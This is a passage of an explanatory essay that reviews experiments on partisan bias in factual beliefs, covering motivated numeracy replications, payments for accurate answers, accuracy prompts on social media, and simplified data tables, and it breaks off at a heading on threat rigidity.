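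In a paper summarised by the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan and Peters also criticised the small sample and reported that they had reproduced the effect themselves. Connor and colleagues say that second study included 1,596 people, but note that replications by other laboratories are more persuasive.

The statistician Andrew Gelman published the two sides' emails on his blog, in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018). Sloman defended his report, saying the results were systematic and opposite to Kahan's. Gelman thought the new study might be too noisy for us to learn much from it. A reader of the blog illustrated the problem with two imaginary experiments. The first has 60 people and a statistically significant effect (p = 0.03). The second has 20 people and a nonsignificant effect (p = 0.25), and its author announces a failure to replicate, although the two effects are nearly identical in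 size.

Larger studies followed, and reviewers have counted them differently. By 2020 Connor and colleagues knew of three successes by other teams: Washburn and Skitka's study of several American controversies, three experiments by Khanna and Sood on firearms, and an Australian study of climate change by Nurse and Grant. In their own experiment, 746 people, mostly British, read a table about a strict immigration policy and radicalisation. Participants interpreted it in line with their politics, but this bias was no stronger among the more numerate. The researchers had planned to test 1,600 people but ran short of money, so they could have missed a modest effect.

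For *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance and tested a large sample of 3,000 people. They found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted only one independent success (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results. The mixed results included Persson's study and Guay and Johnston's *Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022). Stagnaro and colleagues then ran the most demanding test so far. Because Kahan and Peters had blamed earlier failures on small, unrepresentative samples, the team recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the American population. One of the original authors had already confirmed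 that the panel was representative enough.

They used the original numbers and assigned each participant to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them, so numeracy did not widen the gap.

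On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the gap was larger in the less numerate half (19 points) than in the more numerate half (2 points). This is the reverse of the original pattern, although the difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.09). Taxes were the only topic with a pattern like the original, and that could also have been chance (p = 0.07).

These results count against the idea that people of all abilities check equally selectively, because the formula shows that the gap would then grow with skill. Numerate people may be less selective, or the gap may have another cause. Another reader of Gelman's blog suggested that people may lean towards their preferred option when they choose an answer, without calculating any differently. This lean would matter most for people who can't work out the table and have to guess. It would also tell us little about what they believe, since a guess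 in favour of their side may only be a show of support.

Stagnaro and colleagues asked people beforehand what they believed about the topic. After they accounted for these beliefs, the effect of politics fell only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. Agreement with a person's prior belief had a further effect of 6.1 points. This is better evidence of a political motive than the original experiment provided, but it isn't conclusive. A survey question measures prior beliefs only roughly, and whatever it misses may show up as an effect of politics.

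In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) give more weight to prior beliefs. They tested 1,000 people, giving some an easier graphical version of the task, and found no significant motivated numeracy when they sorted participants by politics. They then sorted participants by what they had believed about the handgun ban or the skin cream before seeing any data. This time, numeracy helped more when the data agreed with those beliefs, for both skin cream and guns. Because no political group has a position on skin cream, Yu and Opfer concluded that people were defending their prior beliefs rather than their politics.

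That conclusion calls for caution. Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis in advance, and their participants did no better overall than chance. On the skin cream question, people were right 61 per cent of the time when the data contradicted their prior belief and only 37 per cent when the data agreed with it, which neither loyalty nor ordinary stubbornness would lead us to expect.

In surveys, people who score well on tests of reasoning or scientific knowledge are often more politically divided over contested facts, and none of these experiments refutes that finding. The Cultural Cognition Project reports this pattern for climate change and, between religious and non-religious Americans, for evolution. Surveys can't show why it occurs. In one of the project's studies, division over climate change increased with scores on a measure of open-minded thinking. If the measure works, identity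 protection doesn't explain that result well, since open-minded people should do less of it. High scorers may instead have read more, from sources their own side trusts.

### How a neutral fact becomes a marker

Kahan and colleagues stress that very few facts become signs of loyalty. Americans divide along political lines over the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, but not over the health risk of mobile phones, even though phones emit radiation and nearly everyone carries one. Neither the size of the danger nor the difficulty of the science explains the difference, since few people could assess either technology themselves.

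HPV is sexually transmitted, and the argument about vaccinating adolescent girls became partly about whether it would encourage them to have unprotected sex. People could therefore take a parent's opinion of the vaccine as a sign of her views on sex and the family. They can't infer anything similar from an opinion about mobile-phone radiation. The Cultural Cognition Project blames the widespread rejection of compulsory HPV vaccination entirely on reckless decisions by governments and private organisations. That is a strong claim from a single case, because we can't know how Americans would have reacted to the same vaccine if those decisions had been better.

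An experiment on the Zika virus gives more direct evidence of the cause. The project's researchers found that Americans who read neutral information about Zika did not split along cultural lines, while those who read material linking the virus to global warming did. Material linking Zika to illegal immigration also split participants, but the cultural group that was more alarmed in the global warming version was less alarmed in this one. The researchers call such links antagonistic memes, meaning stock arguments that tie a position on some risk to one side of a dispute about how people should live.

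The experiment measured people's feelings about Zika shortly after they had read about it, so it can't show whether a lasting marker of group membership would have formed. It does suggest that a new risk, including AI, could become divisive because of the issues people link it to in early arguments. Politicians or campaigners may create these links on purpose, but Kahan and colleagues think they can also form by accident.

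Once a factual belief marks group membership, disagreement about it can spread even among people who have no wish to defend their side. Most of what anyone knows about science comes from other people. Kahan and colleagues point out that we usually consult people who share our outlook, because we find it easier to judge who among them is knowledgeable. This works well for antibiotics, since a conservative's friends and a liberal's friends give the same advice. When their friends give opposite advice, as they do about a belief that marks membership, the same habit can lead either person to a true belief or a false one.

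## Paying people to be accurate

People who misread Kahan's table about handguns lost nothing by it, and most political surveys don't penalize wrong answers either. A Republican who tells an interviewer that unemployment rose under a Democratic president, when it actually fell, may believe her answer or may just enjoy giving it.

Researchers can test whether people firmly believe their answers by offering an accuracy incentive, a reward (usually money) for answering correctly. If Democrats and Republicans disagree less when they can earn money this way, part of the gap between them probably didn't come from firm belief. People who were sure of their answers would stick to them, at least if they trusted the researchers to mark the answers fairly.

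A gap that survives payment is harder to interpret, and Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, use a simple model to explain why. Suppose an interviewer asks a Democrat whether unemployment rose or fell under a Republican president. "It rose" is the answer that suits her party, and she thinks it is true with probability p. Count the satisfaction of giving a true answer as 1. On the same scale, let I be the value of the payment for a correct answer, and let c be the pleasure she takes in giving her party's answer, true or not. Then:

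value of saying "it rose" = (1 + I)p + c

value of saying "it fell" = (1 + I)(1 − p)

She will say that it rose whenever c is at least (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

Suppose she thinks the chance that unemployment rose is only 30 per cent, and c is 0.6. Without payment the threshold is 0.4, so she says it rose although she thinks it probably fell. A payment worth 1 doubles the threshold to 0.8, and she now says it fell. But if she had put the chance at 45 per cent, the same payment would have raised the threshold only from 0.1 to 0.2, and she would still have given the answer that favors her party. At 50 per cent no payment would change her answer, because both answers are equally likely to win the money.

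People may therefore stay divided even when paid to be accurate because they sincerely disagree, because they value cheering for their side more than the money, or because they don't know the answer. Bullock and colleagues tried to identify the last group by also paying people to admit that they didn't know.

### Small payments in political quizzes

Their first experiment, in October 2008, included 419 Americans who identified with a party. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each question. For half of them, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The researchers estimated that each entry was worth about 17 cents. On the eight questions that divided the parties, including one about casualties in Iraq, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was 11.8 per cent of the answer scale without the reward and 5.3 per cent with it, a fall of 55 per cent.

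In the second experiment, 795 partisans recruited on Mechanical Turk in 2012 estimated figures by moving a slider. Payments of 10 cents to $1 per correct answer reduced the gap from 14.5 per cent of the scale to 5.8 per cent. Another group could also earn a smaller sum by choosing "don't know". They chose it 48 per cent of the time, and the gap fell to 2.8 per cent, 80 per cent below its level without payment.

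The 80 per cent figure is easy to misread because it partly reflects people choosing "don't know". Bullock and colleagues placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, so those answers could not contribute to the gap. If the two parties chose "don't know" equally often, the 48 per cent of answers that were "don't know" would alone shrink the gap from 5.8 to 3.0, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Paying for "don't know" revealed how many people were unsure, but those who still gave an answer were apparently about as divided as people who had no "don't know" option.

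Choosing "don't know" doesn't prove complete ignorance either. The slider covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess had about a 20 per cent chance of being right. When "don't know" earned a fifth of the full payment, it was worth as much on average as a blind guess, and 46 per cent of answers were "don't know". Bullock and colleagues infer that these participants thought every part of the scale about equally likely, but some may have had a vague idea and preferred certain money to a gamble. Still, in the published version, Bullock and colleagues (2015) reasonably conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognise how little they know. Someone who picks her party's answer because she has no better one should be easier to inform than someone who is convinced of it.

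In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked nationally representative samples about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. In 2004 they offered some of their 618 participants $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, with 1,511 participants, they offered a third of them $2 per correct answer and showed another third a message asking them to answer as accurately as they could. Both the money and the message significantly reduced the differences between the parties' answers. Prior and colleagues concluded that many people treat factual questions about the economy as questions of opinion unless something prompts them not to.

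Peterson and Iyengar made the test harder by choosing facts that politicians were disputing at the time, on topics including climate change, crime by immigrants and voter fraud in the 2016 election. They also let participants select news articles to read before answering, as Peterson explained in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020). Rholes and Wabitsch report in *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (2026) that payment reduced the partisan divide by a third. The other two-thirds remained even though participants could earn money and read about the facts first.

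That result is more typical than the larger effects Bullock and colleagues found. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises a reanalysis by Matthew Graham of Temple University, which covers 44 American studies and 242 survey questions. On average, Democrats and Republicans were 19 per cent of the scale apart in ordinary conditions and 14 per cent apart when researchers tried to discourage partisan answers. Payment worked better than most other methods and removed about a third of the gap. These averages may understate how much cheering goes on, since a small reward won't stop everyone. Researchers also chose the questions because they expected partisan answers, so the gap on a typical factual question is probably smaller.

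### True news from the other side

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to news headlines in four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Each participant judged the accuracy of 16 headlines, half of them true and half false. The researchers chose half to appeal to Democrats and half to Republicans. Some participants could earn 50 cents for getting at least 13 right, or $1 for at least 15.

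The reward cut partisan bias by about 30 per cent. Bias here means the number of headlines a person believed that favoured their own side, minus the number they believed that favoured the other side. Most of the improvement came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Participants accepted 37 per cent of these without payment and 52 per cent with it. They also accepted slightly more true headlines that favoured their own side (67 per cent, up from 62). But with or without payment, they believed about a third of the false headlines that favoured their own side.

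Without payment, liberals judged 10.9 of the 16 headlines correctly and conservatives 9.3. Conservatives who could earn the reward got 10.1 right, which closes about half of the gap. However, this overstates how much the reward narrows the gap, because it compares conservatives who were offered the reward with liberals who weren't, and the reward improved liberals' judgments too.

Money can also strengthen a directional goal. In the second experiment, which had 998 participants, Rathje and colleagues paid some people for predicting which headlines members of their own party would like. They meant this to resemble social media, where people earn approval by posting what their friends enjoy. Others could earn money both for predicting what their party would like and for judging accuracy. The researchers scored each person by subtracting the number of false headlines she believed from the number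 of true ones:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| For accuracy | 3.0 |
| For predicting what allies would like | 1.8 |
| For both | 2.4 |

Across the four groups, rewarding people for identifying what their allies would like made them less accurate. The evidence comes mainly from combining the groups, since the drop from 2.0 to 1.8 could easily be chance. Participants who had thought about what their allies would like were also more willing to share stories that favoured their side, whether true or false. In the model of the football supporter's answer, an accuracy reward raises a, the weight on being right, while the social reward seems to have raised b, the weight on agreeing with the group.

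### When payment changes little

Payment should have no effect on a bias that people sincerely hold. Zhang and Rand (2023) tested this in *Sincere or motivated?* with 3,206 Democrats and Republicans, who rated the accuracy of non-political headlines, such as one about a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet. After each rating, they saw the rating of a previous participant, described as either a Trump voter or a Biden voter, and could revise their own. This advice always matched the average rating of professional fact-checkers, so following it would have earned participants the most money.

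Democrats shifted their ratings less towards good advice when it came from a Republican, while Republicans took advice equally well from both parties. Zhang and Rand expected the Democrats' bias to shrink when more money was at stake, because following an opponent's advice might be unpleasant but would earn them more. However, raising the maximum bonus for the revised rating from one cent to $10 did not significantly reduce the bias.

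When Zhang and Rand asked which party's members had done better in an earlier round of a task, Democrats tended to name their own, although Republicans had been marginally more accurate. A $10 bonus for a correct answer didn't change this tendency, so the Democrats apparently did think that Republicans were worse at the task. Participants who then learned that the other party had won 17 of 20 comparisons revised their opinions substantially in its favour. They needed information about their opponents, which the bonus couldn't provide. Loyalty may still have contributed to the Democrats' mistaken belief in the first place.

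Belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election also seems to be largely sincere. Graham and Yair (2023) found limited signs of expressive responding. However, only about half of those who endorsed the fraud claim were confident that it was true, and the rest merely suspected it.

Two recent experiments on economic forecasts reached very different results. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes one that Graham ran in April and May 2025, after Donald Trump's return to office had made Republicans much more cheerful about the economy and Democrats much gloomier. Graham asked more than 2,800 people to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet released. Some could win $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations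 without the bonus and by 0.38 with it, a drop that could be due to chance.

Rholes and Wabitsch asked Americans in September 2024 and again in March 2025 to forecast inflation over the coming year, and collected 2,017 responses. Some participants received a fixed payment, while others could earn up to $10, paid a year later, if their forecast proved accurate. The reward reduced the partisan gap by about 70 per cent, on a measure that compares the whole spread of each party's answers.

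Part of that large effect probably comes from extreme answers, which change an average much more than a median. In March 2025, Democrats without the accuracy reward predicted inflation of 14.9 per cent on average, but their median forecast was 5 per cent. The Republican median was 1.8 per cent. With the reward, the medians were 4 per cent for Democrats and 2 per cent for Republicans, so the gap narrowed from 3.2 points to 2, or by a little over a third. People who predict enormous inflation may be protesting against the president, or they may not be taking the question seriously.

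The reward had the most effect on supporters of the party out of power, Republicans in the first wave and Democrats in the second. Rholes and Wabitsch reasonably take this as a sign that partisanship had influenced the forecasts, since a lasting difference in what Democrats and Republicans know about inflation wouldn't reverse within six months.

### Cheering, thinking harder or guessing the marker's answer

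When a payment does narrow the gap, it may do so by stopping people from giving answers they don't believe to support their side. Some people certainly do this. Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which had more people in it. About 15 per cent of Republicans chose Trump's crowd, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats. Faulty memory or biased news can't explain this, because they could see the answer in the photographs.

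Payment may also make people think harder or more fairly. Prior and colleagues give the example of a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate. She reasons that a Republican is president, so unemployment must be high, and stops there. If a dollar depended on her answer, she might remember that her friends had all found jobs recently. Bullock and Lenz's *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) distinguishes this kind of biased inference from insincere answers. The Democrat's first answer is sincere in the sense that it is the conclusion she reaches when nobody gives her a reason to look further.

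People may instead work out which answer the researcher will pay for. Rathje and colleagues told participants that non-partisan fact-checkers had decided which headlines were true. A conservative who thinks fact-checkers are biased could give the answer she thinks they chose and earn the money without changing her mind.

How much the gap matters depends on which explanation is right. If people are cheering, they know the facts and can use them when they vote. But people who are reasoning carelessly will probably do the same when they vote, so their unpaid answers are the better guide to their behaviour. Bullock and colleagues found that answers to factual questions predicted people's votes less well when the answers earned money. Without payment, a typical step towards the Democratic end of the answer scale was associated with a 22-point rise in the chance of supporting Obama, compared with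 13 points with payment. They interpret this as evidence that cheering makes facts look more important to voters than they are. However, careless reasoning could also explain the result if it shaped both the unpaid answers and the votes.

Asking people directly hasn't settled the matter. Rathje and colleagues paid some participants for accuracy, and only 2.6 per cent of them said they had answered against their beliefs to get the money. Among participants not paid for accuracy, only 4.5 per cent admitted to calling a headline true or false because they liked or disliked it. But people willing to mislead a researcher about a headline may also lie about their reasons, and people who reason carelessly may not notice that they do.

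The researchers also tried an appeal without money, telling participants that other people value accuracy and that they would see their own score at the end. Acceptance of the other side's true headlines rose from 35 to 44 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the cash reward. This makes it less likely that people changed their answers only for the money. But they still knew that someone would mark their answers, so they may have tried to guess the marker's answer.

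The timing of the offer can help separate cheering from thinking. In one design, Khanna and Sood mentioned the payment only after participants had read the question. By then, any bias could already have affected how participants took in the information, but the money still gave them a reason to report their conclusion honestly. The method works properly only once per person, since anyone who has earned money on one question will expect it on the next. Participants could also think again before answering.

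Graham calls his own approach "betting on the future". Participants predict a figure that the government hasn't published yet, so they can't look it up, and the researcher's opinion of the economy doesn't affect who wins. Someone who distrusts official statistics might still predict the number she expects the government to publish instead of the one she thinks is true, but otherwise this design largely removes the problem of people guessing which answer the researcher will mark correct.

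To distinguish cheering from thinking, researchers can also record what people do before they answer. Payment had no detectable effect on which articles Peterson and Iyengar's participants chose to read, which suggests it changed what they reported more than how they looked for information. Graham had people write down their thoughts before making a prediction. Those who could win $2 spent longer on the questions and were more likely to leave the survey page, perhaps to look things up, but the content of their reasoning was much the same. Combining predictions with a record of people's thoughts is probably the best available way to tell the three explanations apart, but payment had so little effect on the gap in Graham's experiment that there was little change to explain.

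Rholes and Wabitsch did find a large effect. They attribute it to "cheap talk", their name for cheering in surveys, and reason that cheap talk should vanish when people are paid to be accurate. But payment could also eliminate careless inference, so their result doesn't show which of the two it removed.

Another method doesn't involve payment. People often label a statement as a fact because they agree with it, and Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, studied whether they do this partly to express agreement. Participants sorted facts from opinions in a less partisan way when they could first say whether they agreed with a statement, because they then had less reason to express their view through the label.

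In Graham's reanalysis of the 44 studies, the methods for reducing partisan answers had no clearly greater effect on people with strong party loyalties, or on educated people, who know better which answer helps their side. This is puzzling because both cheering and biased inference should be more common in these groups. Deliberate cheering explains some of the reduction in partisan answers when people are paid, but nobody has established how much.

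### Rewards outside the laboratory

Outside experiments, people seldom gain anything by being right about politics. *The Myth of the Rational Voter* argues that weak incentives are a major cause of political irrationality and cites Bullock and colleagues' results as support. The voter in the earlier example could expect to gain a thousandth of a cent from choosing the better policy, and she will probably never learn whether she was right. A correct answer in Bullock and colleagues' first experiment was worth about 17,000 times as much.

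A bet rewards accuracy if both sides can agree on how and when to settle it. People can easily bet on next quarter's growth figure, but it is much harder to bet on whether a handgun ban saved lives, since nobody can observe the same city without the ban. Delay also weakens the reward. Rholes and Wabitsch assumed that a payment loses a fifth of its value to people for each year they have to wait. At that rate, a promise of $10 in twenty years is worth about 12 cents today, which is a problem for forecasting tournaments on the long-term risks of AI.

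Professional forecasters have their incomes and reputations at stake, but their forecasts can still differ by party. Rholes and Wabitsch cite work by Kay and colleagues that found a gap between Republican and Democratic professionals in forecasts of economic growth, but not of inflation.

Covid is among the topics where Graham found the least evidence of expressive responding, so partisan answers about it may have been mostly sincere even though people's own health was at stake.

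Using daily Gallup surveys, Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found that politics affects what Americans say about their personal finances less than what they say about society. Koh, Monninger and Wang (2025), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, found the same difference in people's expectations across presidential elections from 1992 to 2020. Higher stakes may explain the difference, since a household that misjudges its income can end up in debt. But people also have better information about their own situation, as Koh and colleagues point out, so they have less need to infer it from who is president.

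People's spending is also a check on whether they mean what they tell interviewers. Rholes and Wabitsch cite several studies in which partisan optimism or pessimism about the economy affected how much people spent. A family that buys a car because its party won the election risks far more than a survey bonus, so at least some partisan beliefs about the economy must be sincere.

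## Attention, effort and the difficulty of the question

A person reading Kahan's table about handgun bans may glance at the figures, find them tedious and answer with what she already believed about guns. Her answer will probably match her party's, even if she has no wish for it to be true. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, argued that people fall for false political headlines mainly because they don't think enough, and less because they want to believe them.

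Sometimes accuracy never crosses a person's mind, for instance when she forwards a headline because it is funny. At other times she would like to be right, but checking is hard and she settles for the answer that comes to mind. We can add this to the model of the football supporter, again with invented numbers. Suppose she expects her first answer to be about d points away from the truth, and let e be the cost of the effort needed to check it. If a is the weight she puts on accuracy, she will check when:

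a × d² > e

With a = 1, d = 20 and e = 600, she doesn't check, because 400 is less than 600. She would check if someone doubled a by paying her, or cut e to 300 by doing part of the work for her. Changing her loyalty, b, would make no difference, because it isn't in the formula. If she isn't thinking about accuracy, she behaves as if a were zero, and a reminder might restore it.

Carelessness alone wouldn't produce partisan errors, because Democrats and Republicans who skimmed the same table would take the same shortcuts and make the same mistakes. For their mistakes to differ, they must either start from different beliefs or want different answers. In *The Psychology of Fake News*, Pennycook and Rand favour the first explanation. People could acquire different beliefs honestly by following different news channels.

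### Careful people and false headlines

Much of their evidence comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Pennycook and Rand combined 14 studies in which Americans took this test and rated the accuracy of real headlines from social media. They measured discernment, or how much more people believed true headlines than false ones. High scorers were more discerning than low scorers, whether or not the headlines suited their party. If people used their reasoning skills to protect their identities, we would expect high scorers to be more easily fooled by false headlines that favoured their side. Experiments that made people deliberate also reduced belief in false headlines, regardless of party.

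A partisan bias can leave discernment unchanged, however. A Democrat might believe 80 per cent of the true headlines that favour her party and 40 per cent of the false ones, but only 50 per cent of the true headlines that favour Republicans and 10 per cent of the false ones. Her discernment is 40 points for each party's headlines, even though her belief in those favouring her own side is 30 points higher for both true and false headlines. In the 14 studies, people believed more of the headlines that suited their politics, and this political fit mattered much more for overall belief than their reflection scores did. Pennycook and Rand respond with the Bayesian objection about priors.

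### Reminding people about accuracy

People also share headlines they wouldn't believe if they stopped to think. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found that a headline's truth had a large effect on whether people judged it accurate but little effect on whether they intended to share it. MIT News describes an experiment in which participants had to judge each story's accuracy before deciding whether to share it. The proportion of false stories they were willing to share fell from about 30 per cent to 15.

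The researchers attributed half of the original sharing to inattention, a third to belief in the stories, and the remaining 16 per cent to people sharing stories they knew were false. The figure for inattention may be too high, since someone who has just called a story false may be embarrassed to say she would share it.

An accuracy prompt is a gentler intervention that reminds people to think about whether something is true, without offering a reward. Researchers usually ask participants to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline, then ask how likely they would be to share each of a series of others. They have also tried short videos, tips for spotting false news, and telling participants that most people value accuracy.

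Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments of this kind that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, willingness to share false headlines averaged 34 without a prompt and 31 with one, a relative fall of about 10 per cent. Willingness to share true headlines stayed at about 40. The gap between the two, which Pennycook and Rand call discernment, therefore grew from roughly 5 points to 9. They report this as a 72 per cent increase, which is correct, but the percentage is large mainly because the original gap was small.

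The prompts had the most effect on headlines that people found implausible, and they can't help someone who sincerely believes a false story. They also worked better on headlines that suited a participant's own party, which people were otherwise more eager to share. The prompts had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the researchers' attention checks.

Within an experiment, the effect lasted through 20 to 30 headlines, though it was somewhat stronger for the first four. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) describes two field trials that better show how long it lasts in ordinary life. In a trial with 33 million Facebook users, researchers replaced about three ordinary advertisements per person with prompts over three weeks. Among users who had shared misinformation the week before,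 the first prompt cut the proportion who shared any in the next hour by 2.6 per cent, or about 6 people in every 10,000. The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks.

On Twitter, researchers showed very active users about three accuracy prompts a day for more than a week. Among those who had recently shared misinformation, the chance of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7 to 6.3 per cent. Prompts apparently need to be repeated often to keep working.

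*On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* settled part of a dispute about whether the prompts work for Republicans. Researchers from both sides worked together to analyse data from 27,828 people in 70 different ways. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, but the effect differed significantly by politics in half of them. In the pooled experiments, Pennycook and Rand found a weaker effect among Republicans in samples from Mechanical Turk but not in more representative ones. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, they acknowledge that they don't know whether prompts work on the few people who spread very large amounts of misinformation.

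Other teams have found smaller effects. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) found no effect in its first 701 participants and a small one after adding another 882. *The Effects of Accuracy Salience and Affective Polarization on Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Byles and colleagues) found an effect among 785 people who said they shared political news, but not in the broader sample specified in the original plan. Among the 785, a prompt improved discernment by only 0.14 points on a six-point scale, whereas people were about one point more willing to share a headline that suited their party. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a study of 16 countries in which prompts improved what people shared in some countries,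 but not in those where people believed more misinformation.

The prompt in Calianos and colleagues' experiment didn't change how important people said accuracy was, which fits the idea that it redirects attention without changing values. But a person who isn't thinking about the truth may well be thinking about what her friends will enjoy, so loyalty could still determine what she shares. These experiments also measured sharing, so they don't show whether a reminder changed anyone's beliefs.

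### Making the table easier

If people fall back on their beliefs because checking is hard, doing some of the checking for them should reduce partisan errors. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested this in two experiments with about 1,000 British participants each. They used a table like Kahan's, but about German towns, some of which had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. In one version, support for Islamic extremism rose in 181 of the 242 towns with relaxed rules (75 per cent) and in 87 of the 104 other towns (84 per cent), so it was less likely to rise where the rules were relaxed. Other participants saw the opposite result, or a table about skin cream.

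Everyone attempted the problem once without help and once with it. In the first experiment, the help was a written step-by-step explanation of the calculation, including the resulting percentages. In the second, the researchers put the percentages in the table beside the original numbers.

They then compared people who scored unusually high and unusually low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers obedience to authority, conservatism and traditional values. About a third of each sample fell into one of these groups. High scorers should welcome a table that links prayer rooms to extremism, and low scorers should welcome the opposite. The gaps below show, in percentage points, how much more often people were right when the correct answer was welcome. The gaps for the second attempt in the first experiment are calculated from the averages that Gustafsson and colleagues report.

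| Help | Participants | Gap without help | Gap with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Low scorers | 18 | 14 |
| Written explanation | High scorers | 23 | 9 |
| Percentages in the table | Low scorers | 19 | 13 |
| Percentages in the table | High scorers | 33 | 2 |

Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that the explanation reduced bias only slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance, while the percentages reduced it substantially. In the second experiment, high scorers' success rate with the unwelcome table rose from 31 to 62 per cent. The two kinds of help may differ less than they conclude, because the high scorers' gap shrank in both experiments and each gap compares two groups of only about 40 people.

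The written explanation contained the same percentages, so anyone who read it could have answered without arithmetic. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many people didn't read it properly. If so, even the effort of reading a paragraph put them off. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because no group saw the table twice without help.

The gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers can shrink without any change in people's motives. Suppose 20 per cent of people can read the table and the rest guess, choosing the answer that suits them 65 per cent of the time. People will be right 72 per cent of the time when the answer is welcome and 48 per cent when it isn't, a gap of 24 points. If help raises the proportion who can read the table to 80 per cent, the figures become 93 and 87 per cent, a gap of 6 points. The people who still guess favour their side as much as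 before, but there are fewer of them. Kunda's theory also predicts a smaller gap, because clear evidence makes it harder to find a plausible excuse.

Baker and colleagues (2020) had less success in narrowing the political gap by making problems easier. They gave 1,202 Americans six tables each, some simplified with rounder numbers and added totals. People got more of the easy problems right, but the gap was about as large as on the hard ones. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that participants still had to realise that they needed proportions, choose the right numbers and calculate them. When the table gives percentages, people only have to compare two figures.

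Yu and Opfer instead showed the proportions by drawing each group of cities as a line of the same length, with one colour for cities where crime rose and another for cities where it fell. On their first attempt, 56 per cent of people answered correctly with the lines, compared with 43 per cent with the table. That is about 30 per cent more correct answers. The 75 per cent greater accuracy that Yu and Opfer report is the increase in the odds of a correct answer. The lines helped as much with questions about skin cream as with questions about guns, and didn't measurably reduce the influence of politics.

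### Less time to think

Strömbäck and colleagues showed 1,211 Swedes tables about refugees and crime, gender quotas and company performance, and skin lotion, and made thinking harder for some of them by allowing only 45 seconds per table. The time limit should widen the political gap if partisan errors come from haste, and narrow it if people need time to argue themselves into the answer they want.

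The time limit made people less accurate on both political tables but had no clear effect on the gap, which was 14 points for refugees and 13 for quotas across the whole sample. This gives little support to either explanation. But the test was fairly weak, because people with unlimited time took a median of only 56 seconds, compared with 32 for those with the limit. Many people in both groups may have given the tables little thought.

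### When the question is easy

Participants' answers followed their politics even on Baker and colleagues' easy tables, which is a problem for the idea that partisan errors come only from avoiding effort. In one example that Gustafsson and colleagues give, the numbers are 20 and 10 in one row and 15 and 15 in the other. It takes little arithmetic to see which row has the higher proportion. The researchers had also accidentally made every problem in the experiment solvable by comparing just the two numbers in a single row, so even a lazy participant could have got them all right. Participants spent about a minute on each problem on average, so most of them probably weren't clicking at random.

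Some participants may have misunderstood the instructions, which asked what the table showed, and told the researchers what they believed about guns or climate change. They could have made this mistake without wanting to defend their party. Others may have seen the right answer and refused to give it.

The photographs of the two inauguration crowds are harder to misread. Carelessness might explain why 4 per cent of Democrats chose the smaller crowd, but it could explain why 15 per cent of Republicans did only if Republicans were nearly four times as careless.

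Inattention and lack of effort can explain many mistakes on hard questions, and why people share some stories they would recognise as false if they thought about them. They can't explain why partisans give wrong answers to questions that anyone can answer at a glance. Those answers are good evidence that loyalty affects what people say, but the more obvious the truth is, the less likely people are to believe the wrong answer they give.

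## Threats of harm and threats to identity

Danger could make people's reasoning more or less accurate. A woman who hears that burglars have broken into two houses on her street has more reason than before to judge her own risk correctly, and fear may make her care more about accuracy. But fear may also make it harder for her to concentrate, so that checking takes more effort.

A threat of harm is a danger to a person's safety, health, income or comfort, such as burglary. An identity threat is information or treatment that challenges the worth or standing of a person or their group, such as a report that supporters of their party are unusually gullible. Someone who accepts bad news about burglaries can protect herself by buying a better lock, but accepting the report about her party would only make her feel worse. This difference might explain why threat seems to make people more open to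 evidence in some experiments and more defensive in others.

### Threat rigidity

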